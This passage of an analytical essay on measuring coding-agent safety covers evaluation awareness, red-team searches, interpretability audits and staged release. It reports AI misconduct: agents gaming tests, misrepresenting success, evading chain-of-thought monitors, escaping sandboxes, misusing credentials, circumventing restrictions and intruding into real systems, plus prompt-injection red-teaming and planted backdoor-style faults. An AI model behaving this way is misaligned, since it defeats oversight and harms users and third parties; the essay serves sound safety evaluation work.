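These findings are consistent if a model that detects a test tries to do what it guesses the tester wants. In a scenario built to tempt a model into deception, the right answer is probably obvious once the model suspects a test, so awareness makes it look better. In the test of warnings, models often guessed wrong about what the tester wanted, and awareness made them look worse.

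*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides independent support from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. It distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that its abilities were being tested. Counting both kinds of reasoning as evaluation awareness would hide this difference.

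The effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose the coding agent deletes something without authorisation in 2 per cent of risky jobs, and recognises half of the risky jobs in a test as tests. If it guesses that the testers are looking for carelessness and deletes nothing in those jobs, the test would show a rate of 1 per cent. If it guesses that they want the job finished at any cost and makes unauthorised deletions in 10 per cent of those jobs, the test would show 6 per cent.

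This explanation is plausible but rests on few experiments. Researchers could test it by repeating the Apollo tests while telling the models that the purpose was to see whether they could finish a difficult job. If covert actions increased, the explanation would look much stronger. It would also help to measure the gap between tests and real work for failures other than ignoring warnings.

If the explanation is right, the gap OpenAI found may not stay in the reassuring direction. A more capable model should be better at inferring what a test is for, so it should make fewer of the mistakes that lowered the scores of these six. Its score could then rise without any improvement in its real work. A model acting strategically to pass would be especially likely to infer the test's purpose correctly. OpenAI therefore can't treat the gap measured in one generation of models as a safety margin for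 the next.

A test can also mislead even when the model doesn't realise it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security systems in a realistic test and believes the job is real. The test may still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use if the test's designers later give the model a security role that works differently.

### Measuring what a model noticed

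The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought. That rate needs to be compared with the rate in real use, as OpenAI did for its replayed conversations, because models also suspect a test when there isn't one.

A model may also notice that it is being tested without mentioning it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos, which behaved as if it were aware of being tested while its reasoning showed no sign of it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* looked at openly available models in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, and most of them almost never mentioned a test. If a model rarely mentions being tested, the test could be convincing or the model could be leaving its suspicions out of its written reasoning. Researchers can look for awareness in a model's internal computations, but the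 company can't if it has access only to the model's outputs.

In the same work, awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surroundings were realistic. An engineer asking the agent to free some space is a plausible source of risk, but a folder containing both irreplaceable customer records and a note explaining why nobody would miss them is implausible, however authentic the file names look. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking also eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

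*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, recommends making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, because better models are quicker to spot made-up data or inconsistent tool replies.

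The most useful check for a company is to take decisions from real work, stage similar ones in a test, and compare how often the agent fails in each, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The company doesn't need to know what the model noticed, because any gap matters for prediction, whatever its cause. The check needs records of real use, so the company can run it on the old version before a release but on the new one only afterwards.

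### Comparing two versions

A test can most easily replace a track record when a company only wants to know which of two versions is safer. Suppose it gives both versions the same 1,000 risky tasks, and the old one makes 30 unauthorised deletions while the new one makes 10. If both versions were equally prone to unauthorised deletions, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about once in 450 comparisons. The company could run this test in a few hours.

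A test ranking holds in real work only if being tested changes both versions' behaviour in roughly the same way. In OpenAI's study, the gap between test and real-work results differed by as much as 27 percentage points between models, so a model that scored 20 points higher than another in the test could still have been the worse one at work. The models' order held up reasonably well overall, but a small lead is weak evidence, and a lead of any size is less reliable if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one.

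Test tasks also have to resemble the tasks that cause trouble. For the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, OpenAI's difficult prompts were hardly better than chance at predicting whether real failure rates would rise or fall when the change was large. OpenAI had more success with a model built for long tasks. After incidents led it to pause internal use of the model, it turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on them made it safer in real use. It advises matching tests to real tasks in length as well as content, because an agent may take many individually harmless steps before it does damage.

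The company should build its comparison from its own near-accidents, at full length, and include enough of them to detect a large difference. It should also be suspicious if the new version improves on every staged task while engineers in a small trial report no change.

### Estimating a known failure

Estimating a failure rate is harder than ranking systems by risk, because the test has to get the size of the risk right. A deliberately difficult test will exaggerate the risk, but the company can correct for this if it knows how often the previous version failed in the test and in use.

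Suppose the old version of an agent made an unauthorised deletion in 4 per cent of staged full-disk jobs and 1 per cent of real ones. The new version makes one in 2 per cent of the staged jobs. If the ratio of four to one holds, it should make one in 0.5 per cent of real full-disk jobs. If such jobs make up 1 in 10,000 of the agent's tasks, they will cause 1 unauthorised deletion in every 2 million tasks.

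The company can get the frequency of full-disk jobs from its logs, but it also needs enough deletions in real jobs to measure the 1 per cent. The ratio is the weakest part of the calculation, because it is reliable only if the new version treats the test as the old one did. The result covers only deletions in full-disk jobs, so the company has to repeat the work for every other kind of failure it knows about. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which should eventually show how stable such ratios are from one model to the next.

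Outside researchers can supply some of the evidence from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. Rates this high are easy to measure, since 2 per cent is about 170 sessions. For a failure that never appeared, the same collection would support an upper limit on its rate of only about 1 in 2,900 sessions.

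When the known failure is too rare for either count, the company can use the line through the ten highest scores instead. The scores need to come from a random sample of ordinary tasks rather than a set of difficult ones, because the line describes how risk is spread over all the agent's work. Adding tasks written to be dangerous would make the forecast meaningless.

### Searching for severe failures

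For failures that OpenAI can't accept even once, knowing the failure rate is of limited use, and it makes more sense to try to cause the failure. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to do this. The agents change a task or its environment, see how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and trying to get out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to recover lost data. Each failure also lets OpenAI check whether its safeguards would detect the problem and contain the damage.

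A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but it is poor at showing how likely the failure is. Jones and colleagues explain that it can find cases too rare to ever come up in practice. It can also miss real ones because it tries the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on attempts that nearly succeed. If an auditor finds a deletion, the company can block the command or change the permissions without knowing how often the deletion would happen, but it can't infer that rate from a search that finds nothing.

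The number of failures found is also a bad measure of how thorough the search was. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on researchers who compared two automated tools for attacking agents through prompt injection. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of a small model to resist each set, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. The new attacks succeeded on up to 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set, and on up to 11 against the other.

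With only forty tasks, that difference is weak evidence, though the larger set also did worse in three of the four comparisons the researchers ran. They attribute this partly to repetition. A tool that finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters.

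The researchers' system sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding a new one. Agents trained with it resisted more than 99.5 per cent of the ready-made attacks in a public test. But attackers given about 250 tries to rewrite their instructions still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots. A search that stopped after a few attempts would have missed these, so when judging a clean result, the number of attempts matters as much as their variety.

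The company should therefore ask its auditors to list the distinct ways they found to make the agent delete data, with the number of attempts for each, rather than give a total. It could also plant a few faults in a copy of the agent and see how many the auditors find, as Anthropic did in its exercises. When the auditors find a real route to an unauthorised deletion, the company should check by hand that it works, close it, and add it to the fixed tests for the next version.

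## Evidence from inside the model

Engineers let traffic onto a new bridge before it has any track record because they know how it carries weight. They can calculate whether each beam will hold from the bridge's dimensions and the strength of its steel, even under loads the bridge has never carried. If somebody understood a coding agent equally well, the company would need only a short trial, mainly to check that understanding.

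They would have to identify the internal computations that separate authorised from unauthorised deletions and show that these work the same way in unfamiliar situations. They would also have to show that no other computation can lead to a deletion. This is probably the hardest part, because nobody designed the agent's internal structure. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes such systems as grown more than built. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also hope that understanding a model's mechanisms will give more assurance about its behaviour, but they describe many unsolved problems.

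### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from them. To build a probe for unauthorised deletions, researchers would collect activations *h* from tasks where they know whether the agent had permission to delete. They would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is high when the agent lacked permission. On new tasks, a score above some threshold would raise an alarm.

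Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internal mechanisms, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. They also take little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. But suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of unauthorised deletions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other tasks. If 1 task in 100,000 involved such a deletion, the probe would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every deletion it caught. The company would therefore use it to choose tasks for closer review.

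If a probe like this raised the share of deletions that monitoring catches from half to 90 per cent, the trial for the 1-in-100,000 claim would shorten from 30 days to about 17. But monitoring would have to catch 90 per cent of real deletions, and the probe may detect something that only accompanied the failures in its training examples, such as the word "backup".

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a more complete inventory. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so a single neuron usually responds to an incoherent mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

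*h* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once, so most of the *f*s are zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the list of known features is that incomplete, the lack of one for concealing deletions is only weak evidence that the model has none.

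Probes and features show correlations, so researchers use steering to test whether a represented concept affects behaviour. They take a direction *v*, such as the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers, and replace the model's activations *h* with *h* + *αv* while it runs. The number *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative value suppresses the concept. If suppressing a feature for "these tables are unimportant" stops the agent from deleting the tables, the feature probably contributes to the decision.

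*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that turns activations into text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes include invented details, such as a king who wasn't in the original text. In one check, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit into a steering direction, and used it to change the rhyme about half the time.

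### The chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, but it can be misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most worrying one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

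Mythos 5 could recognise output from real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of the outputs.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent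 of runs.

The written reasoning mattered more in another incident, in which an internal research model attacked outside companies and stopped when it recognised one of them. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions 5.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model stopped every time. Editing a chain of thought and observing what changes therefore provides better evidence than reading it.

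These results also point to a weakness in monitors that read the chain of thought. Anthropic found that a new set of these monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A coding agent that writes "these tables are only test data" could mislead a monitor in the same way, unless the monitor also checks the tables.

Anthropic nevertheless trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure how to interpret results from steering-like edits and tools that read activations.

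### Finding planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden fault into a model and see whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that it did so. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know what the fault was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Amodei briefly describes a game of this kind at Anthropic in which some teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

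Three successes in four attempts is promising but weak evidence of a success rate. If the teams were equally able and worked independently, the true rate could be as low as 25 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. People also can't play the game again once they know the answer.

AuditBench gets around this by having an AI agent investigate 56 faulty models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and claiming that code written to fit particular tests is a complete solution. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten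 final guesses was right.

| Tools given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have another model write many different prompts, so the auditor doesn't have to think of them. None of the three uses activations. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same protection, and slightly reduced success on models with the stronger protection.

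The interpretability tools sometimes found relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use. For the model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, because they often reported faults they didn't have. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a more capable one might use the same evidence better.

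All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted fault, so it doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model. A developer needs to know this as well as how often an audit would find a faulty model.

### Internal evidence before release

Developers have begun to use these methods in their system cards. Anthropic used steering to check its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model had shown no misaligned behaviour, but it did so 8 per cent of the time when researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this work as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

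The original score of zero was therefore poor evidence that the model would behave well when it didn't suspect a test. Steering can have side effects and nobody will use the steered model, so the 8 per cent isn't an estimate of the original model's failure rate in use either. A useful control is to add random directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool can detect unspoken awareness, although nobody can directly check what the model believed.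 The audit of Mythos Preview also found unspoken reasoning about grading in transcripts from the model's training.

The most complete success involved a less serious fault, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with replies that had not. They could then confirm the cause without relying on the tool.

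### From planted faults to faults that arise in training

Auditors who can find planted faults might also be able to find faults that arise in training, though planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in a readable way. A fault that develops over long and varied training could be spread more widely.

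AuditBench shows that auditors' success depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted in a model. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. That gap is larger than the one between ordinary chat and the best tool. A success rate for finding secret loyalties, for example, therefore means little unless we know how the model acquired them. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a new commercial model.

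Some differences have the opposite effect. The AuditBench models were trained to hide their faults, but a model with an accidental fault might not have had such training. Developers also train commercial models much more heavily to give reassuring answers. If that training changes what a model writes more than it changes the model's internal activity, interpretability tools could have a larger advantage on commercial models than they did in AuditBench.

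The PyPI incident is a useful test because nobody planted the behaviour. Anthropic afterwards applied natural language autoencoders to 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the autoencoders' descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. A simpler tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in the relevant sentences than in a matched control, at 11.6 per cent of positions compared with 8.2 per cent.

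These results fit the other evidence that the model's stated confidence wasn't justified, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. For some follow-up answers, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could be a sign of rationalisation, or it could just reflect that the model was writing a justification in its answer.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Tools for looking inside a model still need the right test conditions, because most of them measure the activity that a particular input produces. If an agent deletes backups only when it has a permanent memory, a probe used on tasks without that memory may have nothing to detect.

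Finding planted faults is therefore reasonable evidence that auditors can find similar faults that leave traces under the conditions they try, but weak evidence that they can find a dangerous aim that appears only in unfamiliar circumstances. The tools have also revealed things nobody planted, such as unspoken test awareness and language switching, but neither case involved finding a dangerous aim before the model had acted on it.

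### How much assurance interpretability can give

In 2025, Amodei proposed a "brain scan" for AI models, a check that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any problems they found, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable brain scan within five to ten years.

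His main argument is that a deceptive model can lie when testers ask about its aims, but it should be harder for the model to disguise the computations that produce its answers.

Even with that advantage, internal evidence isn't reliable, because the tools miss part of what happens inside a model and researchers can misread what they do find. Researchers also have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check their findings against. Finding one deceptive computation is much easier than showing that there are none, because whatever the tools leave unexplained may be harmless noise or may include a deceptive computation. A very capable model might even learn to organise its computations in ways that make the tools' results misleading.

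Nanda's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to work directly on important safety problems and measure progress on tasks that can show whether a method helps. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. This is less ambitious than Amodei's "brain scan", but compatible with his plan to use one alongside other techniques.

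People disagree mainly about how reliable the scan will become, and the evidence so far supports the more modest view. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic used interpretability as one of several methods and didn't treat its results as decisive. Better tools could change this quickly. In tests on the model from the 2025 auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents did better with natural language autoencoders than without them, and that agents with these tools could succeed without access to the training data that caused the fault.

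A combination of methods works best if they miss different faults. If a behavioural test and an internal audit each miss half of all bad models, together they miss a quarter when their misses are independent, but half when they miss the same models.

### What a clean audit is worth

Even an audit that can miss faults may provide as much evidence as a long period of use without incident. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its agent deletes data under some condition that arises in one task in a million. The table shows how much an audit that finds nothing would lower that probability, assuming that the audit never reports a fault in a sound agent. The last column gives the amount of incident-free use that would lower it equally.

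| Share of such faults the audit finds | Suspicion after a clean audit | Equivalent clean use |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.9% | 250,000 tasks (13 days) |
| 58% | 2.2% | 870,000 tasks (43 days) |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.3 million tasks (115 days) |
| 99% | 0.05% | 4.6 million tasks (230 days) |

The first two rows use the success rates for AuditBench's hardest models and its best tool. They are only illustrations, because AuditBench's auditors always made ten guesses and never had to declare a model clean. False alarms also make a clean result less reassuring. If the audit in the second row wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound agents, a clean result would reduce the suspicion only to 3.1 per cent.

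The last two rows are out of reach for now. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an audit finds at least 99 per cent of such faults, auditors would have to find about 300 planted ones without missing any. They would also need good evidence that the planted faults were as hard to find as those that arise in training.

At present, internal evidence is most useful as a source of leads, such as the one that led researchers to Opus 4.6's training data. It is also a valuable check on other methods. Steering, for example, cast doubt on Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. A company that uses the agent through its maker's servers usually can't read the agent's activations, so it has to rely on what the maker publishes or an outside auditor reports.

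Internal evidence can't yet support a rate claim by itself. To support the claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 10 million tasks within 75 days, the company needs to start about 94 per cent sure that the agent meets its stricter target of 1 in a billion. If it is already 90 per cent sure, a clean result from an audit that would expose 45 per cent of agents that miss the target would raise its confidence to that level. But an audit for deception might expose fewer than that, because most agents that miss the target might have no hidden aim. For example, an agent that mistypes a path once in 5 million tasks misses the target, and the audit would not detect this.

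## Releasing in stages and deciding when the evidence is enough

A company that doesn't yet trust a new agent with all of its work can start by giving it a small amount. If that goes well, the company can give it a little more. Most people would do this instinctively, but it is hard to judge how big each step should be.

### How far a clean record justifies going

Bishop and colleagues worked out a rule, which they call confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars. They estimate how likely a car is to get through its next stretch of use without a mishap, rather than how often it has mishaps.

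Before the system is used, the assessor estimates the probability *P* that it will never have the mishap in question, or will have it too rarely to matter over the stretch being considered. The assessor supplies no other number and makes no claim about how bad the system is if it isn't that good. Given *P* and a record with no mishaps so far, the theorem gives the lowest possible probability that the next stretch will also have none.

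For the coding agent, the worst case is that a bad agent is only moderately bad. A terrible one would probably have deleted something already, and one that is nearly good enough would probably get through the next stretch too. Let the next stretch be *k* times as long as the record, and let *x* be the chance that a bad agent would have completed the record cleanly. The chance of another clean stretch is then

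(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*),

and the company uses the *x* that makes this smallest. If *P* is 0.9 and *k* is 3, that *x* is about 0.62 and the result is 95 per cent. A bad agent of this kind would average about half a deletion over the record so far, and about one and a half over the next stretch.

For a given *P*, only the ratio between the two stretches matters, so if 1,000 clean tasks justify 3,000 more, then 100,000 justify 300,000 more. The table gives the values of *P* that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a 95 per cent chance of a clean next stretch.

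| Next stretch, as a multiple of the record | Prior belief needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 50% |

In the first row, the record contributes almost nothing, because the company has to start out as confident as it wants to end up. In the last row, a company that gives its agent a 50 per cent chance of being good can still proceed, but it would need about forty stages to get from 1,000 tasks to 1.5 million, compared with six for a company that is 90 per cent sure.

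These results are much more favourable than those from the uniform prior, which required a record 19 times as long as the run to come. The difference comes entirely from *P*, because the uniform prior gives no special weight to the possibility that the agent practically never fails. So the method depends on a prior belief that the company has to justify with tests, replays and audits.

### A schedule for the coding agent

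In one example, Bishop and colleagues start with a single test car. The assessor is 80 per cent sure it is good enough and wants a 90 per cent chance of no mishap, which allows each step to add up to three times the mishap-free driving so far. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. If those 13 car-months pass without a mishap, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

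Suppose the software company is 90 per cent sure that its agent meets a target of 1 unauthorised deletion in 10 million tasks, and wants a 95 per cent chance of no unauthorised deletions in each stage. Each stage can again be three times as long as the record so far.

| Stage | Share of the company's tasks | Tasks in the stage | Total so far | Lowest chance of a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
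| Day 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Depends on prior belief alone |
| Day 2 | 15% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 95% |
| Day 3 | 60% | 12,000 | 16,000 | 95% |
| Next 2.4 days | All | 48,000 | 64,000 | 95% |
| Next 9.6 days | All | 192,000 | 256,000 | 93% |
| Next 38.4 days | All | 768,000 | 1,024,000 | 88% |

The agent has no track record on the first day, so it should do that day's tasks on copies of the data. From the fourth day it does all the work, and the later stages only set review dates.

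The last column falls because the target isn't zero. Over 768,000 tasks, even an agent exactly at the target has about a 7 per cent chance of deleting something. Splitting that stage into smaller ones wouldn't help, because the agent would still do the same number of tasks. The company has to accept the risk, find evidence for a stricter target or make sure it can restore whatever the agent deletes.

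The theorem has three conditions: the failure rate stays the same, one task's outcome doesn't affect another's, and future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. The third is the easiest to break by accident. If a cautious manager gives the agent the easiest 5 per cent of tasks on the first day, the record will only support giving it more easy tasks. A random 5 per cent is a better test, provided the data are copies or have backups. Bishop and colleagues give a similar warning about small trials, since a single test car can't sample every region where the whole fleet will drive.

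This argument holds only while the agent has deleted nothing. If the agent deletes something within its first 16,000 tasks, the company would have to believe either that it was wrong about the agent or that an event with a probability of about 0.16 per cent has occurred. Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to lose all confidence after such an early mishap. They acknowledge that their method becomes inadequate later, because even an acceptable system will eventually have a mishap. By then the company should use the calculations that allow for failures.

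### What should restart the count

Bishop and colleagues say their model holds only for the short periods between upgrades when a carmaker keeps upgrading its cars. The same is true of the coding agent, but a company that restarted the whole count after every small change would never finish. It can often restart only the part of the count that the change affects.

| Change | Effect on the record |
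|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the old one | Restart everything, with old tasks counted at a discount if at all |
| New tool | Restart for every task in which the agent can use it |
| New permission | Restart for every task in which the agent has it |
| New users or new kinds of work | Keep separate counts for each kind of task and recalculate for the new mix |
| New monitoring | Keep the tasks, but measure again what share of deletions the monitoring catches |

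Repairing an agent counts as further training, even though the purpose is to make it safer. Bishop and colleagues caution that trying to remove defects from a machine-learning system may not lower its failure rate, which could instead rise and fall.

A new permission calls for a restart even if the agent rarely uses it. A million clean tasks without access to the backups are no evidence about what the agent does with that access. New users are a smaller change if they ask for the same things, but the company should check the logs to see whether they do. A team of database specialists might request ten times as many migrations as the engineers who used the agent first.

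A new model can also make the old monitoring less effective. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. If the monitor raises fewer alarms for the new model, it may just be missing more, so the company would need to plant deletions again.

These rules work best if the company writes them down before release. Otherwise, when an agent has completed 290,000 of the 300,000 clean tasks it needs, everyone involved has a reason to describe a change as minor.

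### Stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sealed-off environments with no live internet access. In the second, its employees use the model for practical work, and in the third, the model becomes available to people outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

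These stages differ from those in the theorem because each one changes the conditions as well as the amount of use. A model in a sealed environment can't misuse an employee's password, so its clean record there is weak evidence that it won't misuse one later. OpenAI allows for this by relying mostly on containment and monitoring in the early stages, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as the model gains access.

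In 2026, OpenAI found problems through internal use of a model it had designed to work autonomously for long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi recounts that it would get around its instructions and restrictions to complete a task. OpenAI took it offline, built new safeguards and later resumed using it.

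An optimist could fairly call this a successful staged release, since the failures appeared while only OpenAI's staff were using the model, and OpenAI stopped even though this set back its own research somewhat. thezvi praises the pause but objects to part of the response. Iterating this way works if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each symptom, he thinks the underlying problem will eventually cause serious harm.

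The objection also affects counting, because OpenAI resumed use with new safeguards around the model, which restarted the record. A clean record after that would be evidence about the model and its safeguards together. It wouldn't show whether the model had stopped trying to get around restrictions or the safeguards were stopping it. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how models would behave without them. The company can partly avoid this problem by logging each blocked attempt as a failure of the agent, even if nothing was lost.

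Long tasks also change how exposure should be measured. A thousand week-long tasks without a failure may contain as many chances to fail as a million short ones, but they take far longer to accumulate. A record of short tasks doesn't cover what an agent does after being stuck for five days.

### A clean record depends on the search behind it

The intrusions by Anthropic's models show how a track record can change even when the models do not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. In the first, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions into real systems. It disclosed them on July 30.

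In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set from runs that also had internet access but that the first scan had missed. They included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was the earliest known incident, having happened in January, three months before the April one that Anthropic had first reported. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

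Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is much better evidence than the first scan, partly because the search found all four known cases again. This check works like the test in which the company plants deletions to see how many its reviewers notice. But finding four out of four is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a search that catches only 47 per cent of such cases. These four may also have been easier to find because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A transcript with none of the signs the initial scan looked for would never have reached the second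 step, in which one version of Claude judged the conduct of another.

A larger search can also produce a misleadingly low failure rate. Three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold between July and September mainly because the search covered far more transcripts. All four intrusions happened in tests from one outside partner. Its misconfigured environments were connected to the open internet, although Claude had been told they weren't. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no comparable opportunity to intrude, so they shouldn't be counted when calculating this failure rate.

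Other records contain similar delays. OpenAI was late to learn that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, says Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers for dangerous biological and chemical content that the company did not notice for eleven months. In both cases, anyone reading the log in the meantime would have seen a clean record.

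The company should therefore wait before it counts a task as clean. If it usually discovers deletions within ten days, tasks from the last ten days don't count as evidence yet, and it should wait until day 25 to judge a 15-day trial. If discovery took seven months, none of the agent's 75 days in service would count in time to be useful. Checking sooner is far more practical than waiting. A program that compares the files missing each night with those engineers asked the agent to delete could reduce the delay to a day.

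### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest published attempts to combine several kinds of evidence about a model. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Its section on misalignment concerns catastrophic harm, but the same structure would also work for less serious harms, such as deleted files.

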